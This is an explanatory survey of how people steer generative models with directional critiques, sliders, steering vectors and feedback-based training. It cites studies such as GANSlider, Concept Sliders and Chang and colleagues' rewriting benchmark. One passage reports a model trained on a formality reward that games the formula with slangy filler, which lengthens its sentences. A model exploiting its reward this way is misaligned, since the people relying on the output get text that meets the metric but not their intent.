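A slider sets an amount as well as a direction. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) studied how many sliders people can handle. In an online experiment, 138 people used between one and ten sliders to turn one generated face into another. Each slider moved the face along one of the generator's main directions of variation. The sliders had no labels, so people had to discover what each one did by moving it or looking at previews.

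More sliders made the task harder. Each extra slider raised the number of adjustments by an estimated 19%, which implies about five times as many with ten sliders as with one. People also switched between sliders more often, took longer, ended up further from the target and found the work more frustrating. Every participant started with few sliders and moved on to more, so tiredness may have made the later tasks harder, though practice would have made them easier. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

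Each person did half of the tasks with previews, a strip of five small faces along each slider that showed what moving it would do. With previews, people made fewer adjustments and overshot the target value less often. The number of adjustments stopped growing beyond four sliders. People were also more selective about which slider to move next, whereas without previews they tended to work from top to bottom.

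The previews did not make people significantly faster or reduce the workload they reported. They did not significantly improve final accuracy overall, although by one measure accuracy fell slightly less with each added slider. People needed time to look at the small preview faces, which took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to update. Still, of the 51 people who commented on how easy the sliders were to interpret, 37% preferred the previews and 8% the plain sliders.

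Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels on the sliders, which was the most common suggestion. A picture of the result can help someone choose a setting without showing what the slider controls in general. Concept sliders for newer image generators tie each slider to a named attribute. Typed critiques go further, since a user can name any attribute without looking through controls for the others.

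### Finding what nobody asked for

The best argument for picking favourites is that it can change what a person is looking for. Lecture slides from UT Austin reproduce an example from Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators. A user was breeding variations on someone else's picture of an alien's face. In some, the eyes had moved down and the picture began to look like a car, so the user switched to breeding cars. Before seeing those variations, the user would have had no reason to ask for a face that was "more like a car".

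According to the same slides, breeding a complex Picbreeder image directly does not work. The pictures that lead to a car may look nothing like a car, so a person who keeps only the most car-like ones will discard them. Asking for "more car-like" in every round could fail for the same reason. This is less of a problem with a generator trained on one kind of object. Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers could steer towards a chosen shoe because nearly every picture on the way was already a shoe.

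Hall and Yaman's experiment provides some evidence that people like unexpected images. Their program replaced images that were too similar to others with new random ones. Of the 17 new images, 14 were rated above the average for their generation, and the average advantage was 0.67 points on the ten-point scale. Novelty may explain this, but with so few images, it could also be chance.

Surprises are unwelcome when the user is trying to reproduce something exactly. Interactive evolution spares witnesses from having to describe features such as the nose for a police sketch, but Bontrager and colleagues warn that looking at many generated faces may change how a witness remembers the suspect. This influence also makes picks harder to interpret as evidence of what people want, because a favourite may reflect a taste that the program's suggestions created.

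Neither Picbreeder nor the art experiment compared picking favourites with naming changes, and the studies with set targets can't show which is better for someone who is only exploring. The two methods also fail in different cases. In one of Kovashka and colleagues' searches, WhittleSearch found faces that matched the user's description but belonged to the wrong person, while relevance feedback found the right person. They suggest answering yes or no when an image is almost right or completely wrong, and naming a change when it lacks something the user can describe. Their hybrid system accepts both kinds of feedback.

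A generative model could start with several very different drafts, let the user pick one and then take critiques of it. Hall and Yaman mention an existing system for facial composites that combines the two methods similarly. Its users breed faces by picking them and adjust the results with sliders.

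## How well do generative models carry out "more X, less Y"?

Generative models usually change an output in the requested direction, but they often change it too much or too little, and they change other attributes too. Without retraining the model itself, a user can type the critique into the prompt, a developer can add a steering vector to a language model's internal activations, or an artist can attach a small trained slider to an image model. A prompt can name any attribute but gives only rough control over the amount of change. Steering vectors and sliders have a strength setting, but it has no natural units, and a high setting can ruin the rest of the output.

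### Critiques in the prompt

The tenant who types "more formal and shorter" gives the critique in a prompt, but ChatGPT also has settings that work like standing critiques. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis each to More, Default or Less. A setting applies to the current chat and all new ones.

OpenAI's descriptions of the settings try to limit side effects. "Less" warmth, for example, means a more neutral tone with the same length and completeness. The company's sample answers show that this is harder than it sounds. Asked for tips on a job interview, the warmer and the cooler answer both run to 26 words, but the warmer one opens with encouragement and leaves out researching the company and confirming the logistics. (A later section covers the effect of warmth on accuracy.)

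### Splitting the error in two

Chang and colleagues use the attribute space from the first section to measure how well a model follows "more X, less Y" requests. They compute three numbers from the positions of the source text, the user's target and the model's output.

Suppose a tenant has a draft email with formality 0.3 and length 0.5. The tenant wants formality 0.7 and the same length, and asks for "more formal". The model returns an email with formality 0.5 and length 0.8.

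- **Steering error** is the distance between the output and the target. Here it is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36.
- **Miscalibration** is the part of the error that lies along the line from source to target, divided by the length of that line. The email is 0.2 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.5.
- **The side-effect share**, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the part of the error at right angles to that line, divided by the distance from source to output. The email became 0.3 longer and moved 0.36 in total, so the share is 0.83.

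The side-effect share depends only on the direction of the movement. If the email had moved a tenth as far, to formality 0.32 and length 0.53, the share would still be 0.83, though the tenant would hardly notice the extra length. A model that returns the draft unchanged has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1.

### 2,048 rewriting requests

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and plot summaries, and gave each text 32 different targets. Each target changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7. A template turned the targets into requests, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. They scored targets and outputs in the same broad bands, so an output didn't have to match the exact amount that "slightly" stood for.

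Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the main comparison, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing each attribute's level at random. GPT-4.1 did a little better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly fell with size and persisted in every model family. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect share of 0.718.

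Many side effects came from attributes that the models tended to move together. When a request called for harder reading and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 usually made the text more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 on requests that moved reading difficulty and formality the same way, and 0.535 on requests that moved them in opposite directions, such as a request for a formal email in plain words. Chang and colleagues found that many of these links between attributes differed from those in the source texts, which suggests that the model adds links of its own.

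Some of the measured error may come from the formulas rather than the models. When asked which of two texts was more formal, a language model gave the same answer as the formula 73% of the time. As with any soft attribute, a rewrite can miss the formula's target and still satisfy the person who asked for it.

### Better prompts, more drafts or more training

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller model. The first was better prompting. Their earlier prompts had told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural. When they dropped this warning and added specific advice, such as combining short sentences, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every prompt they tried.

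Best-of-N sampling, which generates several drafts and keeps the one closest to the target, worked better. With four drafts, the small model's median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one draft. The small model can therefore produce good rewrites but rarely does so on the first try. Each further doubling of the number of drafts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. The method also needs the target's coordinates to choose the closest draft, and a real assistant told only "more formal" doesn't have them.

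The researchers also retrained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for keeping the steering error small. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change one at a time. The results are averages over 1,024 requests about new texts, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
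|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only against miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only against side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training taught the model to make roughly the right amount of change but did not reduce side effects. The untrained model looks better on side effects than it should, though, because it returned the text unchanged for 13% of requests, which the trained model never did. The last two rows show that a model trained against only one kind of error did worse on the other, so a reward has to cover both.

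The trained model also handled requests to change both attributes, which were not part of its training. Before training, the side-effect share was higher for requests to change the attributes in opposite directions (0.330) than in the same direction (0.216). After training, the shares were nearly equal, at 0.317 and 0.322. The gap closed almost entirely because side effects increased on the easier, same-direction requests, although Chang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes separately.

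One rewrite shows how the reward encouraged easy changes that satisfied the formula but that few editors would want. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model described people as "all like super angry at this guy". The extra adverbs and interjections lowered the formality score, but they also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level from about grade 10 to between grades 12 and 13.

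### Does a second critique help?

Users who get too small or too large a change can ask again. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open language models. A simulated user asked for a story with a specific formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate model scored the result. If the story missed the target, the user replied that it was too formal or too informal and gave both the requested and the measured value. These replies were more helpful than a real critique because they included the size of the error.

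Cheng and colleagues distinguish controllability from calibration. In their main test, a model is controllable if, for at least 90% of conversation openings, each level of formality has some request that produces it. It is calibrated if it delivers the level the user asked for. A model that writes at a formality of 0.3 whenever someone asks for 0.1 is poorly calibrated, but it can still reach 0.3, and an experienced user could learn to compensate.

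All three models tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, leaned towards formal writing. None could reach every level of formality within five turns when the first request contained no examples. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could reach every level by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 3B could not. The stories often overshot the target, even though each follow-up request stated how far off the previous story was.

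For Qwen3 and Gemma 3, five examples and a single attempt worked better than five rounds of feedback without examples. The reverse was true for SmolLM3. A user who has a few emails in the right style may therefore get better results by pasting them in than by repeatedly asking for "more formal".

Larger models did better, but the improvement was limited. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still had an average error of about 0.25 on formality, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. Calibration also depended on the attribute. Gemma 3 4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked to write a string of a given length, which is easy to measure, but poorly calibrated on formality.

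### Models from 2026

Chang and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and Cheng and colleagues' language models are small, so neither study shows how accurately the best current models deliver a requested amount. Newer evidence on side effects comes from *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), which gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026. The prompts asked each model to improve the story, rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

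van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, and under the plain "improve" prompt all three models moved every one of them in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% on average, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories containing a dash went from 26% to 72%. Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made little difference.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by only 32%. It worked best on what the models tend to add, such as emotion words and longer words, but did little to protect what they tend to remove, such as "I" and "my". GPT-5.4 and Claude also overcorrected on contractions, using slightly more than the original.

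The rewrites lost much of what made each story recognisable. A program that compared spelling patterns and word lengths matched 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to the right original out of 300, but only 1% of Gemini's. Random guessing would match 0.3%.

This study suggests that asking a model to leave the rest of a text alone is still a weak safeguard, although a request to improve a story invites some change. It doesn't measure miscalibration, because none of its requests were for "more" or "less" of anything. Its results also fit the formal lean of Cheng and colleagues' small models. If a model drifts towards polished prose whatever the request, that drift would counteract a request for "less formal" and add to the effect of "more formal", which may then overshoot.

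### Steering vectors

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it layer by layer. Steering changes the activations at one or more layers while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector for an attribute and α is the strength. A positive α is meant to increase the attribute and a negative α to reduce it. The film recommender applied the same equation to an estimate of the user's taste instead of the model's internal state.

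The simplest way to find v is to take a difference of means. For formality, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same requests, one formal and one informal, and runs the model on all of them. The vector is the average activation on the formal answers minus the average on the informal ones:

v = mean(h, formal) − mean(h, informal)

If the two averages were (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2), v would be (0.6, 0.2). With a strength of 0.5, the model would add (0.3, 0.1) to each activation. The vector contains every average difference between the two sets, including any the developer did not intend. If the formal answers are also longer, adding v will probably make the output longer too.

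Other methods train the vector by adjusting it until the steered model tends to produce the desired answers. Some vary the steering strength from one word to the next. HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a vector from a written description, so it could in principle turn any typed critique into a vector.

### Vectors against prompts

A good prompt is still hard to beat for steering a model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small open models from 2024, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They steered the models towards 500 concepts and measured side effects on language quality, general abilities and safety. None of the methods that alter activations made the models express the concepts more strongly than the best prompting method did without causing more side effects overall.

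The table gives some of the results for the 2B model on English requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
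| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts most strongly, but its answers were less relevant to the request. The difference of means reduced relevance and fluency by nearly as much as it increased expression of the concepts. Its advantage is that a few examples are enough for much of its full effect.

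These concepts came from a catalogue of features inside the model, and many are unlike the attributes people name in critiques. Vectors do better on broad traits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on targets at three levels of detail. For sentiment, a broad target might be high enthusiasm, and the most specific might be including the word "hooray". The study scored answers from 0 to 4 on a combination of hitting the target, following the request and fluency.

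| Gemma 2 9B, sentiment targets | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Difference of means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

Averaged over all targets, prompting scored 3.10 on this model and the difference of means scored 1.98, but most of the gap came from targets that called for specific wording. The methods were close on broad targets such as "more enthusiastic". Similarly, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) lists a consistently formal tone as an easy target for steering and exactly three bullet points as a hard one.

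Choosing the strength is harder. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the 2B model, the best setting was 0.8 for the difference of means and 14 for RePS, so a setting can't be interpreted without knowing the method. Each method also used one setting for all concepts, but a user who asks for "slightly more formal" needs one suited to that attribute and draft. Too high a setting over-steers the model, as in an example from *When is Your LLM Steerable?* where the reply is full of emojis and ignores the question.

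Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to style. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.3% on multiple-choice exam questions when steered to be more "motivational" and 62.0% when steered to be more "educational". Guessing among four answers would score 25%.

Yang and colleagues found that weak steering could instead improve scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. This suggests that the vectors contain other attributes, some of which happen to be useful, because steering that merely disturbed the model should do harm in both directions.

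Developers may still prefer a vector to a prompt because they can increase its strength continuously and reach stronger effects. A later section discusses whether users do better with such a control than with words, and covers a user study of steering interfaces.

### Concept sliders for images

Prompts give even less control over images. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, and the best one was typically off by 3.5 objects. The generators were worse at placing an object where the prompt said, and the researchers could not control colour saturation by prompt at all. Rewording a prompt can also replace the whole picture. Changing "a person" to "an old person" may produce a different person in a different pose.

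Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, built sliders to avoid this. They worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step the model predicts the noise, ε, in light of the prompt. A slider for age shifts that prediction:

ε_new = ε(person) + η [ε(old person) − ε(young person)]

The difference in brackets plays the same role as the difference of means in a language model, and η sets its size. The researchers train a LoRA, a compact set of changes to the weights, to reproduce the shifted prediction, leaving the original model's weights unchanged. Multiplying these changes by a number α moves the slider. A larger α makes the person older, and a negative α makes them younger.

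The slider stays off for the first steps of generation, when the layout of the picture forms, and then turns on. This preserves the composition but can weaken the edit. Artists can also train a slider on pairs of pictures, which helps with attributes that are hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. Unlike the unlabelled sliders described earlier, these have a meaning the artist chose in advance.

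A single pair of prompts often captures more than one attribute. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the age slider on one pair, moving it changed the person's apparent race or gender in 36% of images. They reduced this to 10% by using many pairs, each naming the same group on both sides, such as an old woman and a young woman. The group cancels out when the model subtracts one prediction from the other, so adding up the differences leaves mostly age.

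Keeping the add-on small also mattered, since without the size limit the figure was 19% even with the extra pairs. However, the method protects only the attributes someone has listed, and the researchers note that choosing them well is still a problem.

The sliders were tested with two automatic measures. One is the change after editing in an image's CLIP score, which rates how well the image matches a description. The other is LPIPS, which estimates how different the original and edited images look to a person. The age slider raised the CLIP score by 3.93 with a visual difference of 0.06, while Prompt-to-Prompt, an earlier editing method, raised it by 1.10 with a difference of 0.15. People's judgements also favoured the sliders in at least one case. Raters saw distorted hands in 62% of ordinary images and 22% of those made with a slider for realistic hands.

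### Range, smoothness and preservation

A slider can do well on both measures and still be unpleasant to use, for example if nothing happens along most of its length and then the face ages forty years at once. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, therefore judge sliders on three properties:

- **Range** is how far the slider can take the attribute. They compare the images at the two ends, measuring how much better one matches "old" and the other matches "young".
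- **Smoothness** is how even the steps are. They score the attribute at each position, rescale the scores and take the standard deviation of the gaps. Scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have equal gaps and a deviation of 0. Scores of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.95 and 1 cover the same range with a deviation of 0.35.
- **Preservation** is how much of the original image survives. They average the visual difference between the original and the image at each position, so lower is better.

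These correspond only loosely to Chang and colleagues' measures for text. Uneven steps make miscalibration likely, since a small adjustment can produce a large change. Preservation is a cruder measure than the side-effect share because LPIPS includes intended changes, such as the wrinkles on a face aged forty years, along with any change to the background.

Ezra and colleagues also removed the need for training. Their method computes all three noise predictions in the equation during generation, so a user can name a new attribute and adjust it immediately. In their tests, generation took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but the method saved 22 minutes of training per slider. This suits typed critiques better, because they can mention attributes that no one has trained a slider for.

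| Ten image attributes, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Range (higher is better) | Smoothness (lower is better) | Preservation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 2.54 | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.283 | 0.018 |

FreeSliders kept more of the original image. The difference in range is small compared with the reported uncertainty of about 0.8 on each figure, and smoothness was about the same. FreeSliders also works on video and sound. In the sound tests, Prompt-to-Prompt had a wider range than FreeSliders (6.75 against 6.04) but changed the original about twice as much.

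Like steering vectors, both kinds of slider are hard to set to the right strength. One attribute may reach its limit at a setting of 2 and another at 8, and equal changes in the setting rarely produce equal changes in the picture. To address this, Ezra and colleagues generate images at increasing strengths and stop where the gain in the attribute no longer justifies the visual change. They then fit a curve to the scores and space the slider's positions so that each step looks about the same size. This improved the overall score of both methods.

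A similar curve could help a system decide what "slightly older" should mean, but measuring one attribute takes 390 images and about half an hour. That is far too slow for a critique that one person types once, though it is reasonable for a slider that thousands of people will use.

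## How can critiques be used to train a model?

To train a model on critiques, developers first have to convert each one into something a training algorithm accepts, such as a pair of answers or a numerical score. RLHF, for instance, requires a person's preference between two answers, but someone who writes "too long, be more direct" has usually seen only one.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether the landlord has to repair a broken boiler, and gets this reply:

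> A broken boiler is stressful, especially in winter. In most cases, yes, your landlord has to repair it. It may be worth noting the dates and taking a few photos.

The tenant's message, "too long, be more direct", contains two critiques, one about length and one about directness, which is a soft attribute. Training on the message should make the model's next reply shorter and more direct from the start.

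Most researchers train on free-form feedback, meaning whatever people type after an answer, and directional critiques are only part of it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of users' messages retried an earlier request with feedback, and 1% expressed praise. The feedback included corrections and clarifications as well as calls for more or less of something. In *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024), annotators examined a sample of WildChat and traced dissatisfaction mostly to factual errors or a need for revision, and less often to style. Results from training on such data therefore reflect the whole mixture, and how much directional critiques contribute is unknown.

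The training methods also differ in how much of the user's wording they preserve. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges them by how much they compress the feedback, from methods that give the model the full text to methods that reduce it to a single number.

### Storing the revision as a preference pair

The easiest way to turn a critique into training data is to have a model rewrite the answer and store both versions. The rewrite might be "In most cases, yes. Note the dates and take photos." The developer labels the rewrite as better than the original, which produces a pairwise comparison even though the tenant never compared the two answers.

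Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. For each answer, let Δ be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, minus the same logarithm for the model before training. The penalty for a pair is

log(1 + e^−β(Δ_revision − Δ_original)),

where β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry penalty again, with βΔ in place of the reward model's score. Training reduces it by making the revision more likely and the original less likely.

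Shi and colleagues built an early dataset of this kind. They had GPT-4 search about 149,000 multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. When a user was dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarised the user's preferences, such as concise and direct answers. A model then answered the same request with this summary as an instruction. Each of the dataset's 20,281 examples pairs the new answer, marked as preferred, with the rejected old one.

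Training on these pairs helped, but on general tests it was only about as good as training without user feedback. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares answers to a fixed set of questions, with a correction for length. The small model Phi 3 won 24.3% of these comparisons before training and 34.9% afterwards, against 32.5% when trained on pairs that GPT-4 had judged without user comments. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly worse with user feedback (39.4%) than without it (40.6%). The advantage of user feedback was clearer on requests that had left real users dissatisfied. On these, Llama 3 trained on user feedback beat Llama 3 trained on GPT-4's judgements 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw what each user had asked for.

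Errors can enter the training data in two ways. The summary turns a complaint about one answer into a general claim about the user, which may be wrong. The tenant who wanted a short reply about a boiler may want a long one about a tenancy agreement. The rewrite may also fail to follow the critique. In a sample of 500 pairs, just over 70% of GPT-4's rewrites matched the user's preferences better than the rejected answers did, compared with only about half of the smaller models' rewrites. Shi and colleagues discarded the smaller models' failed rewrites before training.

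Jin and colleagues made the rewrites directly from the user's message and the original answer. They also had a language model summarise each user's past conversations into a short description, called a persona, and added it to the prompt during training. Personas matter because users' critiques conflict. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% wanted concise answers and 50% wanted expansive ones. Without personas, a model trained on all their critiques would have to use one length for everyone.

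An existing reward model then removed any rewrite that scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. To see how much the feedback contributed, Jin and colleagues repeated the process with rewrites by a model that received neither the first answer nor the user's message.

| Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat requests: preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
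| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on what users had written. Their feedback accounted for about 6 of the 20 points gained on real users' requests, where a language model judged which answer the user would prefer, and for about one point or less on the general tests. The filter, a conventional reward model that selected which feedback-guided rewrites to train on, mattered more. Without it, training on the rewrites improved results on the WildChat requests by only 2.5 points, about a tenth of the gain with it.

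People agreed with the automatic judge that the model had improved. Ten participants each compared answers from the original and trained models at 50 points in real conversations, and they preferred the trained model's answers 72.6% of the time.

A preference pair keeps the direction of a critique only as a difference between two texts, so DPO never receives the words "long" or "direct". If the rewrite is also more formal, training will encourage formality too. Such side effects appeared in every model family in the rewriting tests described earlier. The pair is still more informative than two unrelated drafts, because the rewrite was meant to change the attributes the tenant named.

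### Scoring each word of the original answer

A model can also learn from the tenant's message without writing a second answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) calls its method self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher. The teacher's only advantage is that its prompt includes the user's next message. Training has four steps.

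1. The model answers the request, and the user replies.
2. The developer adds the reply to the original request as a hint about what the user will say next.
3. With this hint in the prompt, the model recalculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer it has already given.
4. Training makes tokens less likely if the hint lowered their probability and more likely if the hint raised it.

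The score for token i is a log-ratio:

Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | request, reply, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | request, earlier tokens).

Suppose the probabilities for three words of the boiler answer are as follows.

| Word | Without the message | With the message | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| "question" | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| "yes" | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.41 |

A model given the critique "be more direct" is unlikely to open with "Great", so that word gets a large penalty. "Question" gets almost no penalty, though it is also filler, because it is still the obvious next word after "Great". The penalty therefore falls where the answer first went wrong. The critique "too long" should have a similar effect at the points where the answer could have ended. After "your landlord has to repair it", a model given this critique is more likely to stop, so the first word of the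 next sentence gets a penalty.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give real examples of this pattern. When a user asked for an email in a formal, professional tone, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received large negative scores. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, all the scores were close to zero, so the model learns very little from a change of topic.

They also justify the method theoretically. Suppose users choose their messages according to the exponential formula given earlier for critiques, and the model updates on the message exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The log-ratio for a whole answer then equals, on average, the user's reward for that answer minus a normalising term. This connects the method to ordinary reward maximisation, but the normalising term also depends on the answer, and real language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

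For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contain about 50,000 user replies. They also tried 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, which include many replies with no feedback. The table shows the scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Test | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
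| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (Arena-Hard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small but consistent for WildFeedback, and the random conversations did little harm. Among the other models, Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on maths and coding, while two versions of Olmo 3 7B mostly gained less than two points. Training Qwen3 4B to reproduce the dataset's answers, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitating those answers.

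The personalisation experiments are closer to directional critiques. A language model played a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries and replied briefly to each one. After 50 replies, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies more than 95%. Training worked as well as giving the original model a full description of the user's taste, and sometimes better. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 replies, the model soon adapted.

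In a longer run, Qwen3 8B learned three preferences one after another, with 500 replies for each, and retained the earlier preferences. One of the simulated users in these experiments disliked filler praise, such as "Good question", and wanted direct answers.

These win rates may overstate how well the method would work with people. The same language model simulated the user during training and judged the results, so a win shows only that the output suited that model. The judge was also told to consider style and ignore factual accuracy, so a model that became brief by leaving out something important would still have won.

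The method uses the full wording of the critique, but only as the model interprets it. If the model associates "direct" with "rude", it will learn to be rude. Adding an explanation to the hint may help. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), which describes a related method for AI agents, reports that a teacher shown only what happened next scored 4.5 points lower than one that also saw the final outcome and a written diagnosis.

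### Teaching the model to give the revised answer first

Another option is to let the model revise its answer and then train it to give the revised version on the first try. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the second step has to be deliberate, because ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with feedback made the models better at revising but hardly improved their first answers.

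Their solution treats each revised answer as if it had been the model's first response. Training makes that answer more or less likely, in proportion to

reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers.

The average subtracted from a revised answer's score affects what the model learns. Suppose correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones 0, and that a quarter of the first answers to a puzzle are correct and all of the revised answers are. A standard method would subtract the revised answers' average score, giving 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from its successes. Subtracting the first answers' average instead gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

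Song and colleagues also tested training the model to predict the feedback. Given the question about the boiler and its own long reply, the model would learn to produce "too long, be more direct". This method trains on the whole critique, while the other trains only on the answer the critique led to. A model trained this way can also criticise its own drafts without a user, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

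Llama 3.1 8B was trained with feedback from a much larger model. The table shows the quality of first answers, given without any feedback.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Revised answers | Predicting feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (share correct) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MATH500 (share correct) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Stories, LitBench (1–10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
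| Varied writing, WritingBench (1–10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The content of the feedback mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced it with a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, the method based on revised answers did considerably worse on both puzzles and maths. But the large gains on puzzles came from feedback that could point to an error in the reasoning, and a critique such as "too long" doesn't do that. The writing tasks are a better guide to critiques of style, but in those tasks a language model both gave the feedback and scored the stories.

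Both methods also need a reward for every answer. The tenant's message doesn't provide one, so the developer still needs a reward model or a judge to decide whether the shorter answer is better. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a judge for both rewards and comments. It trains on the original and revised answers together and adds a separate update to make the model better at revising.

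*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a way to train a model on comments without using scores. The model learns which answers go with which comments, so "too long, be more direct" becomes a label for answers like the one about the boiler. To get a good answer, the developer asks the model for one that would receive a positive comment. This method preserves more of the user's wording than the others do. However, Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to respond so closely to feedback may follow it even when it is wrong.

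### Turning the text into a score

Existing training methods can also use feedback that has been reduced to a number. In Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, a judge describes in words what an answer lacks. A separate model then converts both the answer and the description into vectors, S₁ and S₂, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = S₁ · S₂ / (|S₁| |S₂|).

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A description close in meaning to the answer should indicate that little is missing. If the judge finds nothing missing, the answer automatically gets a 1. The developer then ranks several answers by score and trains on the ranking with DPO or another standard method.

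This works poorly for "too long, be more direct", because the tenant's answer already contains too much. The score also measures shared meaning, not direction. "Too long" and "too short" are both about length and have little to do with boilers, so they would probably get similar scores. A comment that mentions boilers and landlords could describe a worse fault than a terse comment and still score higher.

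Stranges and Yang's main argument for the method is that it produces fewer ties. When a language model rated answers from 1 to 10, most ratings were 7, 8 or 9, and 42.78% of pairs were tied, so those pairs provided nothing to learn from. With the new scores, 2.00% were tied. But a low tie rate doesn't show that the extra distinctions are correct, which is what matters, because random numbers with enough decimal places would almost never tie either.

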